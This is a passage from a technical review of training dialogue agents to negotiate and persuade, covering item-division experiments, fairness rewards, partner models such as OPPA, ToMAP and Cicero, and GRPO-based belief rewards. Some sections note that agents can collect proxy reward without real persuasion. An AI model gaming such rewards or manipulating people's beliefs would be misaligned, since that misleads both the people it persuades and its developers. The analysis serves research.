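These agents could learn little from the −1 penalty for a walkaway, because the simulated partner seldom refused for long and training therefore included few walkaways. Compromise worked better with people. He et al. also built an agent that predicted the type of its next move from human data and used hand-written rules to decide what to offer. When the two sides disagreed, it gave up an item that mattered more to the partner than to itself. It reached deals in 72 per cent of conversations and averaged 5.2 points.

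A second Facebook study, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), ran 1,415 conversations on the same task and found the opposite. A word-level agent similar to Lewis and colleagues' scored 5.30 with people before reward training and 6.01 after it. With rollouts instead of reward training, it scored 6.99, more than the 6.64 that people scored with each other.

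Yarats and Lewis also built an agent that chooses what to do before it chooses its words. For each pool of items, their network sorted messages into 50 groups according to how the conversation tended to continue and what deal resulted. "I need the hat" and "you can have everything else" might belong to the same group. The agent picks a group, and a separate part of the network writes a suitable message. Reward training changed only the choice of group, so it did not affect how the agent worded its messages. This agent's score with people rose from 5.42 to 6.26, and rollouts raised it to 7.45. Only 1 per cent of its dialogues repeated a message, compared with 12 per cent when the reward changed the whole network.

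It is unclear why reward training helped here but not in the other two studies. Yarats and Lewis give no agreement rates, so the improvement could have come from better deals or from fewer failures to agree. Their word-level agent may also have been less stubborn, since reward training did not lengthen its conversations with people. In both Facebook studies, though, adding rollouts to an imitation model helped more with people than reward training did. This may be because an agent using rollouts chooses only among messages that the imitation model would plausibly write, whereas reward training can make unusual messages common.

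A much stronger model also did less well with people than in simulation. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, GPT-3.5 played the item-division game against itself, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the dialogues that scored above average. After ten rounds it reached agreement in 96.4 per cent of games against itself and 76.5 per cent of games with people. Its score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Much of that improvement came from learning to play the game properly, since the original model had often invented items or submitted invalid proposals. People also had more reason to settle because this experiment paid them 20 cents a point.

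### A partner too ready to agree

Chawla and colleagues traced the failures of 2017 and 2018 to the imitation partner, which would accept almost any terms, even a deal worth 8 points to the agent and nothing to itself. An agent trained against such a partner learns that it can insist on what it wants at little risk.

When two copies of the standard reward-trained agent negotiated with each other, they averaged about 1 point each over 388 conversations. In one conversation, they were dividing a book, two hats and two balls. The first copy valued each hat at 3 points and the second valued each ball at 3, so giving the hats to the first and the balls to the second would have earned them 6 points each, not counting the book. But the book was worth 2 points to both, and both kept demanding it. One finally offered to take only the book and leave the rest, but this was the last message before the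 20-message limit, too late to reach a deal.

Kwon and colleagues also concluded that people bargain more aggressively than the recorded dialogues suggest. They had 101 people negotiate with several agents, and even an imitation model trained on the full human dataset scored lower than the people it faced.

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to count the partner's result in the reward, so that an 8–0 deal no longer earned the agent the highest reward. The other was to make the partner less ready to concede.

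### A reward that counts inequality

For the reward they borrowed a formula from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, started from a puzzle: people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one. They showed that this makes sense if some people care about equity as well as their own gain. If one side gets $m$ points and the other gets $n$, the value of the result to the first side is

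$$U = \begin{cases} m - a\,(n - m) & \text{if } n \ge m \\ m - b\,(m - n) & \text{if } n < m \end{cases}$$

The number $a$ measures how much the first side dislikes being behind, and $b$ measures how much it dislikes being ahead. Chawla and colleagues used this value as the agent's outcome reward. Their "selfish" agents have $a = b = 0$, so their reward is just their own points, as in earlier work. Their "fair" agents have $a = b = 0.75$.

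A selfish agent gets a reward of 8 for the 8–0 deal, while a fair agent gets 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2. The fair agent would get 7.25 for the 8–7 deal that was also possible in that scenario.

The fair reward can favor a deal that is worse for both sides. A deal that gives the agent 6 points and the partner 10 earns a reward of 6 − 0.75 × 4 = 3, while a 5–5 deal earns 5. An agent trained on this reward should therefore prefer 5–5.

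The formula also helps explain why people refuse an offer that is worth something to them. Suppose an agent demands 8 points and leaves 2 for a person with $a = 0.75$. The deal is worth 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5 to that person, so leaving with 0 is better. People in this game cannot see the agent's points, so they have to judge its greed from what it asks for.

### The same selfish reward with a tougher partner

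Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, one for each combination of the two rewards and three kinds of partner. They first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the frozen imitation model. Then they froze these two agents and used them as partners for four new ones. All six started as the same imitation model and trained for nearly 16,000 dialogues. If a conversation reached 20 messages, it ended as a walkaway and both sides got 0.

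Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people, 583 in total, and no one took part twice. The averages below count walkaways as 0, except in the last column.

| Agent's reward | Partner in training | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways | Agent's points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 6.88 |
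| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 6.12 |

Almost a fifth of the conversations with the selfish agent trained in the standard way ended in walkaways. Training against a selfish partner halved that share and raised the average score of the people the agent negotiated with by about 1.5 points. Both agents were rewarded only for their own points, but the second agent's training partner was just as stubborn as it was. If the agent never gave way, it would often reach the 20-message limit and score nothing, so it had a selfish reason to compromise.

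Replacing the imitation model with just any other partner was not enough. The selfish agent that practised against a fair one had the most walkaways. It averaged 8.4 points against that partner in simulation, so training gave it little incentive to moderate its demands, and it scored 5.2 with people.

Chawla and colleagues single out the selfish agent with the selfish partner for its superior performance. The evidence for this is good if performance includes what the other side gets, but weak if it means only the agent's own points, which the agent was trained to maximize. Those rose from 5.58 to 5.90, well within the range of chance, and Chawla and colleagues found no significant difference between the six agents on this measure. The agent reached a deal in 90.3% of negotiations, up from 80.2%, but its average points per deal fell from 6.96 to 6.54. Its new willingness to compromise mostly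 benefited the people it negotiated with.

The fall in walkaways is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. Walkaways fell from 19 in 96 conversations to 10 in 103, which is only just significant if you compare these two agents alone. The test that Chawla and colleagues report also includes the selfish agent with the fair partner, and that agent's 22 walkaways in 90 conversations make the contrast stronger. They also trained only one agent for each combination, so some of the difference could come from luck in training.

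They also conclude that the agent learned to find creative deals that help both sides. When there was a deal, the two sides' combined points averaged 13.39 with this agent and 12.82 with the standard one, a gap not much larger than its margin of error. Their example conversation ended with 7 points for the agent and 10 for the person, a sensible trade but not a Pareto optimal one.

The fair reward reduced walkaways further, to 5 or 6 per cent, whichever partner the agent had practised with. The fair agents scored about as many points for themselves as the best selfish agent, and people liked them more and were more satisfied with the result. These results suggest that the partner's interests are worth including in the reward if they can be quantified. A tougher practice partner is more useful when they can't be, for example when the agent is trying to persuade someone to donate.

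Including the partner's interests in the reward can also fail. In simulations, Kwon and colleagues gave an agent an extra point whenever the deal was Pareto optimal. It reached agreement more often, but a smaller share of its deals were Pareto optimal than before. They suspect the bonus was too sparse, since the agent earned none of it for deals that were close to Pareto optimal. The fair reward changes with every point of inequality, which probably makes it easier to learn from.

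Chawla and colleagues did not test the imitation model on people, so their experiment does not show whether reward training is better than imitation. Their walkaway rates also cannot be compared with Lewis and colleagues' failure rates. In nearly 30 per cent of conversations, the two sides entered different deals, usually by mistake. Lewis and colleagues scored these conversations as 0, whereas Chawla and colleagues read them and corrected the entries by hand.

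An agent that has practised only with stubborn partners may concede too much to an easy one. Chawla and colleagues thought that a purely selfish agent would learn best from many kinds of partner, because it could learn when to insist and when to give way. They tried this, but training became unstable once the partner varied. They suggest this happened partly because conversations in this task are so short that the agent has little chance to work out what kind of partner it is facing.

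## Does it help an agent to predict its partner?

An agent that meets both stubborn and compliant partners has to work out which kind it is facing before it can decide how hard to push. To help with this, researchers have added a partner model, the agent's estimate of what its partner wants, believes or will do next. Against simulated partners, this usually raises the agent's score, but by less than reward training does. It is largely unknown whether this also helps with people, because the main studies never compared the same agent with and without its partner model in conversations with people.

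A partner model and a simulated partner can be the same kind of network, but the agent needs the simulated partner only for practice during training, whereas it uses the partner model before choosing each reply, including replies to real people. *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction by contrasting its agent, OPPA, with an earlier method called Deep Dyna-Q. Deep Dyna-Q learns to imitate users from real conversations and then uses the imitation to generate extra practice, while OPPA uses its predictions to decide what to do next. Dialogue rollouts also use predictions this way, but they rely on the agent's own language network to play the partner.

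### Predicting the next move

OPPA works with dialogue acts and chooses each one in three steps. It first picks a provisional act, with a neutral placeholder such as a greeting standing in for the partner's answer. A small network, the estimator, then predicts how the partner would answer that act. Finally, the agent adds the prediction to its description of the conversation and chooses again:

$$\hat{a}_t = \arg\max_{a} Q([s_t, e_0], a), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = \pi^o(s_t, \hat{a}_t), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_{a} Q([s_t, e(\hat{o}_{t+1})], a)$$

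Here $s_t$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ estimates how much reward an act will eventually bring, $e_0$ is the placeholder, and $e(\hat{o}_{t+1})$ encodes the answer that the estimator $\pi^o$ predicts. If the provisional act is to insist on both hats and the estimator predicts a refusal, the agent may offer a trade instead.

The agent predicts its partner's response to a provisional act, so the prediction is less useful if the agent then chooses a very different act. An extra training term keeps the two acts similar at first, and its influence decreases as training continues. Zhang and colleagues first trained the estimator and $Q$ on human dialogues, then trained the agent using its points in the item-division task as the reward.

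OPPA scored 8.8 to 3.9 against the frozen imitation model of Lewis and colleagues. Without the estimator that predicts its partner, it scored 8.2 to 4.2. The imitation model scored 5.4 when playing against itself, so most of the improvement did not come from predicting the partner. The estimator helped more against a tougher opponent that used both reward training and rollouts, where the agent scored 6.7 to 6.0 with the estimator and 5.7 to 5.8 without it.

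The effect was much larger in a booking task, where the estimator raised the success rate from 51.7 to 81.6 per cent. The simulated caller in that task followed hand-written rules, which probably made its answers easier to predict, and it had the same goal as the agent.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 1,000 conversations between people and four agents. OPPA scored 5.2 to the people's 5.1, ahead of Yarats and Lewis's hierarchical agent at 4.8 and the agent with reward training and rollouts at 4.5. But they didn't test the version without the estimator on people, so OPPA's lead may have come from another part of the design. A version that kept the estimator but dropped the term linking the two acts scored 4.7. The averages are also hard to reconcile. If a failed conversation counts as 0 for both sides, both sides' scores should imply the same share of conversations ending in a deal, but OPPA's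 imply about 63 per cent and the people's about 78 per cent.

### Inferring the partner's type

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, built an agent for price haggling that looks one exchange ahead. For each act it might choose, it imagines a wording, predicts the partner's response and estimates the reward from there. The predicted response depends on the partner's personality type $z$, which the agent infers from the conversation. The look-ahead gives act $a$ a weight proportional to

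$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid a, z\right]\right)$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated future reward after the partner responds, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the agent favour the best act more strongly. The agent multiplies this weight by the probability that its reward-trained policy already gave the act.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between a low offer and a moderate one. The low offer is worth 0.6 if the seller comes down and −0.2 if not, while the moderate offer is worth 0.2 either way. On average, the low offer is worth 0.36 with a cooperative seller who comes down 70 per cent of the time, and −0.12 with a stubborn seller who comes down 10 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the setting that worked best, the look-ahead favours the low offer by about 25 to 1 with the cooperative seller, and the moderate offer by about 600 to 1 with the stubborn one.

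For training and testing, Yang and colleagues made seven types of simulated partner by giving an imitation model different rules for changing its price. The most aggressive type held its price until the end, for example, while the cooperative type conceded gradually. They also inserted words typical of each type into its messages. The explicit version of the agent was trained on the correct labels to identify its partner's type. After six of the partner's turns, it was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Its average over all turns was only 43.8 per cent, because early messages contain little information about the type. The implicit version learned to predict the partner's responses without labels.

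Across the seven types, the explicit agent reached a deal in 56 per cent of conversations, the implicit agent in 48 per cent, and the agent trained on reward alone in 47 per cent. But the implicit agent's average reward was nearly as high as the explicit agent's, at 0.15 against 0.16. The agent trained on reward alone averaged 0.00.

The explicit agent gained most with cooperative partners, where the deal rate rose from 57 to 88 per cent. It gave up a little on price, capturing about 89 per cent of the range between the two sides' target prices, while the purely reward-trained agent captured the whole range whenever it got a deal. With competitive partners, the deal rate rose only from 42 to 44 per cent.

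These results show that an agent can adapt to types that researchers have defined and labelled. Real buyers and sellers have no such labels, and their words may not reveal their type. Yang and colleagues did not test the agent on people.

### Working out what the partner wants

An agent can also try to infer its partner's priorities, which it needs to know to propose a good trade. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained a network to do this using conversations between people. In their main dataset, two people play campsite neighbours who divide packages of food, water and firewood. The network gives each item a score between 0 and 1 based on the conversation so far, and the items are ranked by score to predict the partner's order of priority.

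Training compares the items two at a time. If the partner truly values item $i$ above item $j$, and the network gives them scores $o_i$ and $o_j$, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; 0.3 - (o_i - o_j))$$

If water should rank above food, and water scores 0.6 and food 0.5, the loss is 0.2. The loss is zero once water leads by at least 0.3. The study had few campsite dialogues, so it added the item-division dialogues of Lewis and colleagues, with books, hats and balls renamed as food, water and firewood. It also turned participants' written reasons for needing each item into short artificial dialogues.

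After five messages from the partner, the network predicted the full order of the partner's priorities correctly 63.6 per cent of the time, against about one time in six by guessing. It got the top priority right 82.8 per cent of the time, against about one in three by guessing. On 100 of the dialogues, one of the researchers got the full order right in 75 per cent and the network in 66 per cent. The network still got the full order right 45.2 per cent of the time when it was trained only on the renamed item-division dialogues, so some of what it learned carries over between tasks.

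The network was less accurate when the two sides had different priorities (60.3 per cent) than when their priorities were similar (68.8 per cent). This is unfortunate, because different priorities make trades possible. Chawla and colleagues suggest that people who compete for the same items state their preferences and offers more openly. The network also made mistakes when people gave away, out of sympathy, something they valued.

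Chawla and colleagues did not connect the network to a negotiating agent, so they did not measure whether its predictions lead to better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language-model agents negotiated over several issues. Those with information about the other side's preferences often identified the main priorities early and explicitly, but this knowledge did not reliably give them a bargaining advantage. Even when an agent knows its partner's priorities, it still has to learn what to offer in return for what it wants.

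### Modelling a persuadee

Persuaders face a related problem, since the best argument depends on what the persuadee believes. In the donation study by Zeng and colleagues, the agent estimates the persuadee's personality at every turn from the latest exchange. The estimate is a set of 81 numbers, produced by a network trained on questionnaires that people in the donation dialogues had filled in. The agent uses the estimate and a summary of the conversation to choose among 27 persuasion strategies. A retrieval system then finds a suitable reply, mostly from recorded human messages.

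Agents with the personality estimate generally collected more reward than those without it in tests of 240 simulated dialogues for each version. However, the small networks that estimated those rewards predicted poorly. The network for donations explained about 16 per cent of the variation in the human data, the one for changes of mind 6 per cent, and the one for agreement 1.5 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero. An agent could therefore collect more reward without persuading anyone to give more. It's also unclear what the personality estimate measured, because the simulated persuadee's character could drift.

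*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) gives a clearer test of what a partner model adds in persuasion. Its persuaders, language models with 3 billion parameters, argue for controversial claims against a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. After each exchange, the persuadee rates its agreement with the claim and with its opposite, and these ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 1. The reward is the increase in this score divided by the largest increase still possible. Moving the persuadee from 0.5 to 0.625 gives a reward of 0.25, while the same increase from 0.75 gives 0.5.

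ToMAP adds two kinds of prediction to the persuader's prompt. The persuader first lists objections that someone might raise, and a separate network then estimates how strongly the persuadee agrees with each. For the claim that the office of US vice president costs too much, one objection might be that the vice president has to be ready to take over. The persuader can concentrate on the objections that matter to this persuadee.

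Han and colleagues trained the attitude network on earlier conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, using the ratings Qwen gave. The network predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.7 per cent for GPT-4o.

They then removed or replaced parts of the design. The figures below show how many percentage points the persuadee's agreement rose after each side had spoken three times, averaged over three collections of claims. All are for persuaders built on Qwen2.5-3B.

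| Version of the persuader | Rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 |
| Untrained, with both predictions in the prompt | 8.2 |
| Reward training, no predictions | 14.7 |
| Reward training with predicted objections only | 11.9 |
| Reward training with both predictions (ToMAP) | 19.2 |
| Reward training with objections and the persuadee's true ratings | 19.4 |

The untrained persuader gained nothing from the predictions, which fits the finding that language models don't automatically turn knowledge of a partner into strategy. It learned to use the predictions through reward training. With predicted objections alone, the persuader did worse than with ordinary reward training, perhaps because it used its short messages to answer objections that the persuadee did not hold.

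A persuader that knew the persuadee's true ratings did barely better than one that estimated them with a network that was wrong 40 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the network is reliable, but it could also mean that a persuader needs only a rough idea of which objections matter.

ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. By the tenth turn, it had raised agreement by 10.6 points more than an agent trained on reward alone, which had stopped making progress.

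### Errors inherited from the simulator

A partner model trained on a simulated partner also learns that partner's unrealistic habits. Predicting the simulated partner more accurately can then lead to worse decisions with people. Suppose a firm demand earns 8 points if the partner accepts and 0 if not, while a soft demand always earns 5. The simulated partner accepts firm demands 90 per cent of the time, so an agent with an accurate model of it expects 7.2 points from a firm demand and makes one. If people accept only half the time, the firm demand earns an average of 4. With a less accurate model that estimated acceptance at 60 per cent, the agent would have expected 4.8 points and chosen the soft demand, which is better with people.

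OPPA is vulnerable to this problem even though its estimator was first trained on human dialogues. Its simulated partner learned from the same dialogues, so the two probably share gaps, and OPPA could score well against that partner despite them.

Han and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they tested their persuaders on models they had not used in training. The table gives the average rise in agreement for each persuadee.

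| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, reward training | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, reward training | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

With the persuadee from training, the partner model added 4 to 5 points to both persuaders. With the other two persuadees, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.8. The largest gain, for the Qwen persuader with Phi-4, mostly offset a loss caused by reward training. In a further test on larger models, the partner model added about 4 points with another Qwen model and nothing with GPT-4o-mini. Some of what ToMAP learns evidently helps with other persuadees, but the benefit is less dependable.

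People may differ from Qwen more than another language model does. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and judge the persuadee's final attitude, and the experts matched the persuadee's own rating 78 per cent of the time. This suggests that the ratings fit what the persuadee wrote, but this check did not test whether the arguments would persuade a person or whether the attitude network could predict that person's views.

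### Cicero's predictions of human players

Learning from people avoids some of these errors. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is the best-known agent to plan with a partner model based on human behaviour. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then move simultaneously. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, had found that self-play alone did not prepare an agent well for playing with people. In a version of the game without conversation, an agent trained this way was superhuman with two players but did badly among several people, because it had not learned the norms that human allies expect.

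Cicero therefore starts from a model that imitates human moves, given the board and the conversation. It then assumes that each player wants a good result but does not stray far from what people usually do. In the planning algorithm, player $i$ chooses a strategy $\pi_i$ to maximize

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the value of the strategy given what the other players do, $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the strategy departs from it. With a large $\lambda$, Cicero expects players to behave like those in the data. With a small one, it expects them to do whatever benefits them most.

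Suppose the imitation model gives an ally a 10 per cent chance of breaking a promise, and breaking it would improve the ally's position by 0.2. The predicted chance of betrayal rises to only 12 per cent when $\lambda$ is 1, but to 45 per cent when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Cicero can therefore account for the risk of a broken promise without a separate test for lies.

Cicero's judgement of positions and moves was trained on the game score, but its language model was trained to imitate messages from 40,408 human games. During play, the language model wrote messages to fit the moves that the planner had chosen for Cicero and the player it was writing to. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical or likely to hurt Cicero's position. The score therefore affected what Cicero talked about, but no phrase became more likely because it had helped to win a game. This protected Cicero's English from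 the drift that Lewis and colleagues had seen.

In 40 online games with people in 2022, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. This is good evidence that an agent can plan well among people when human data keeps its predictions close to how people play. But Bakhtin and colleagues did not run these games with the predictions removed, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed to the result. The result also doesn't show that rewarding an agent for outcomes teaches it to persuade, because Cicero's dialogue model was not trained that way.

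Cicero probably did not win by talking, either. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero and varied what some of them could communicate. Letting through only messages about moves helped most, but it added just 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), which was too small to distinguish from no effect. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

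Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games of Diplomacy between Cicero and people, in which players recorded their intended moves before any discussion. They counted a message as persuasive if its recipient then switched to the move it suggested. Cicero won nearly every game but was less persuasive than the human players. One likely reason is that Cicero considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not plan how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and its plans could not represent asking a question or explaining a decision.

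## What goes wrong when the only reward comes at the end?

Training on an outcome reward reinforces every message in a successful negotiation, including messages that made no difference or did harm. Credit assignment is the task of working out which messages contributed to the result. Poor credit assignment makes learning slow, and when every attempt at a task ends the same way, the agent may learn nothing. Rewards during the conversation can help with both problems, but an agent can learn to collect them without getting better results.

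### Credit for words that made no difference

Under the discounted rule that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, words in the same conversation differ in credit only because of their position. If an agent scores 8 points when its average so far is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 0.72. Training then reinforces a final "deal" almost three times as strongly as the earlier word, even if that word was part of a question that uncovered a good trade. A word from a rude remark in the same place would also get about 0.72.

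These errors average out, but only over many conversations. Suppose that asking what the partner wants raises the final score by half a point on average, and that other factors make scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Distinguishing the effect from chance would take nearly 300 conversations with the question and as many without it. Lewis and colleagues' whole training run had 4,086 conversations, and the agent had to learn everything else from them too.

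GRPO removes the variation in final reward that comes from some scenarios being easier than others, but it still gives useful and useless messages in the same conversation equal credit.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO also needs the conversations in a group to end differently. If a persuader gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ conversations in a group have the same result is

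$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out. A persuader that succeeds 10 per cent of the time learns nothing from about 66 per cent of its groups of four. With groups of eight, the figure is about 43 per cent, but each group takes twice as many conversations. At a success rate of 1 per cent, even 92 per cent of groups of eight are silent.

The problem returns once the agent is good at the task. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, and such groups are as common at a success rate of 90 per cent as at 10 per cent. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that a pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO the strongest signal at a success rate of 50 per cent. That rate has to hold within each scenario. If a persuader always convinces half of its partners and never convinces the other half, it averages 50 per cent, but GRPO still learns nothing because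 the rewards within each group are identical.

Scoring deals in points produces fewer ties than scoring them yes or no, but a group in which every conversation ends in a walkaway still gives the agent nothing to learn from. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and samples new ones. *Selective Rollout* (2026) and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) both point out that DAPO has to finish the attempts before it can discard them. With a success rate of 10 per cent and groups of four, the agent has to complete about twelve conversations for every four it can learn from. The simulated partner also has to write its half of the discarded conversations. Discarding groups also doesn't help the agent learn from scenarios in which it always fails.

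Failed conversations may still differ in how close they came to success. *TRCA* (2026), a method for long tasks in general, therefore relies on rewards for individual steps when all attempts in a group have the same outcome. In persuasion, this requires a way to measure progress before the partner decides.

### Asking the persuadee after every turn

Liu and colleagues get such a measure from the simulated persuadee in PERSUARENA. In their method, PROBE-RPO, a program copies the conversation after each of the persuadee's replies and uses the copy to put three yes-or-no questions to the persuadee's model. These are whether the persuader understands the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee is more open to the proposal than before. The program then discards the copy, so the questions do not affect the real conversation and the persuader never sees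 the answers.

The program doesn't just record "yes" or "no". It subtracts the probability that the model gives to "no" from the probability it gives to "yes", which produces a number between −1 and 1. The average over the three questions is the persuadee's belief $B_t$ after turn $t$, and the process reward is half the change in belief:

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

Liu and colleagues reward the change in the persuadee's belief because rewarding the level of belief would also reward the persuader when the persuadee was receptive from the start.

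In one test conversation, a laboratory manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to preregister a study and replicate its result before submitting it for publication. The scientist resists any kind of pressure. The manager's first two messages leave the scientist's belief close to −1. The third offers a concrete 30-day plan without forms or committees, which earns 0.716, and the fourth leaves the terms to the scientist, which earns 0.242. The scientist accepts after the fifth message.

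Those two messages earned 96 per cent of the process reward in the conversation. This is fairly typical, because the persuadee's model usually answers with very high confidence, with 83 per cent of its answers above 0.95 or below −0.95. The reward therefore tends to arrive in a few jumps, but the jumps come near the messages that caused them.

The persuader also gets an outcome reward. It is 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the persuadee has not decided and −3 for rejection. A separate model then judges the persuader's strategy on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score minus 3 is added to the outcome reward. The total reward is

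$$R = R^{\text{out}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. During training, every message in a conversation gets the same GRPO advantage for the outcome. It also gets the weighted belief rewards from its own turn onwards, adjusted for the group's average. A message therefore gets no credit for a rise in belief that happened before it.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade the larger Qwen3-14B. They then tested the small model on 120 new scenarios, again with Qwen3-14B as the persuadee. The table shows how the conversations ended.

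| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Undecided | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Trained on the decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the decision and judge's score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on belief changes only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| PROBE-RPO (all three) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
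| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |

The untrained persuader was seldom rejected but usually failed to get a decision. PROBE-RPO turned many of these undecided conversations into acceptances, but it also led to a few more rejections.

The judge's score raised full acceptance from 24.2 to 35.8 per cent even though it also comes at the end. This may be partly because the score can differ between conversations that end in the same decision. Even with the judge's score, all four conversations in a group had the same outcome reward in 21 per cent of groups, rising to about 35 per cent late in training. With PROBE-RPO, this happened in 10 per cent of groups, and the belief rewards still gave the agent something to learn from in 83 per cent of those.

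The gap between 52.5 per cent with belief rewards and 35.8 per cent without them may overstate their benefit. Liu and colleagues trained each version once and picked its best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by results on the test scenarios. The version without belief rewards was also still improving, from 21.7 per cent at step 60 to 35.8 per cent at step 80, the last step they tested. Belief rewards clearly sped up learning, but it's less clear that they raised the level the agent could eventually reach.

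Asking the questions added only about 14 per cent to the time the persuadee took to reply, though. A separate judge after each turn would have been about as fast, but would have required another model in memory.

### Receptive partners who never decide

The persuader trained only on belief changes did worse than the one trained only on the decision, winning full acceptance in 19.2 per cent of scenarios, but it won more conditional acceptances than any other persuader in the table. It had learned to make the persuadee receptive, but its reward did little to encourage it to press for a commitment.

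Giving belief changes too much weight caused the same problem. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight, $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 1, the best result fell from 52.5 to 30.0 per cent. Both persuaders brought the persuadee to the same average final belief, 0.67. But in conversations where belief ended above 0.5, the persuader with the lower weight won full acceptance 67 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other.

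A persuadee who accepts conditionally has already changed its mind almost completely, so moving it to full acceptance adds little belief reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the weighted belief rewards averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance.

The decision itself is worth 2 points more when acceptance is full, which should easily outweigh this. However, the update divides the outcome reward by its standard deviation within the group but leaves the belief rewards unscaled, so they have more influence than their size suggests. They made up about 16 per cent of the advantage when $\lambda$ was 0.5 and 27 per cent when it was 1.

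To see which messages each reward favoured, Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages by type. Messages with practical details, such as who would do what and by when, were associated with an acceptance rate 16 percentage points higher, but earned the least belief reward of the thirteen types. Open questions about the persuadee's concerns earned the most belief reward but had no significant link with acceptance. Timing may explain some of this, because the details usually came after the questions, when belief had less room to rise.

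Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar trouble in the laboratory scenario, although nobody had trained it on belief rewards. It brought the scientist's belief to its maximum by the sixth turn, then spent four more turns without getting a decision. A persuader trained on belief changes would have received no reward for seeking one at that point.

The training results did not reveal the problem, so anyone who used them to choose the weight $\lambda$ would have chosen the worst of the three values that Liu and colleagues tried. With $\lambda$ at 1, the persuader had the highest acceptance rate on its training scenarios and the lowest on new ones. Between steps 60 and 80, its acceptance rate rose in training but fell from 25.0 to 17.5 per cent in the test.

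### Why belief rewards can change the best strategy

There is one way of cheating that the belief reward rules out. Over a whole conversation, the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2} = \frac{(B_1 - B_0) + (B_2 - B_1) + \dots + (B_T - B_{T-1})}{2} = \frac{B_T - B_0}{2}$$

because every belief between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The laboratory conversation went from −1 to 1, so its belief rewards add up to 1, however many turns it took. An agent can't earn more by prolonging the conversation, or by upsetting the persuadee and then reassuring them.

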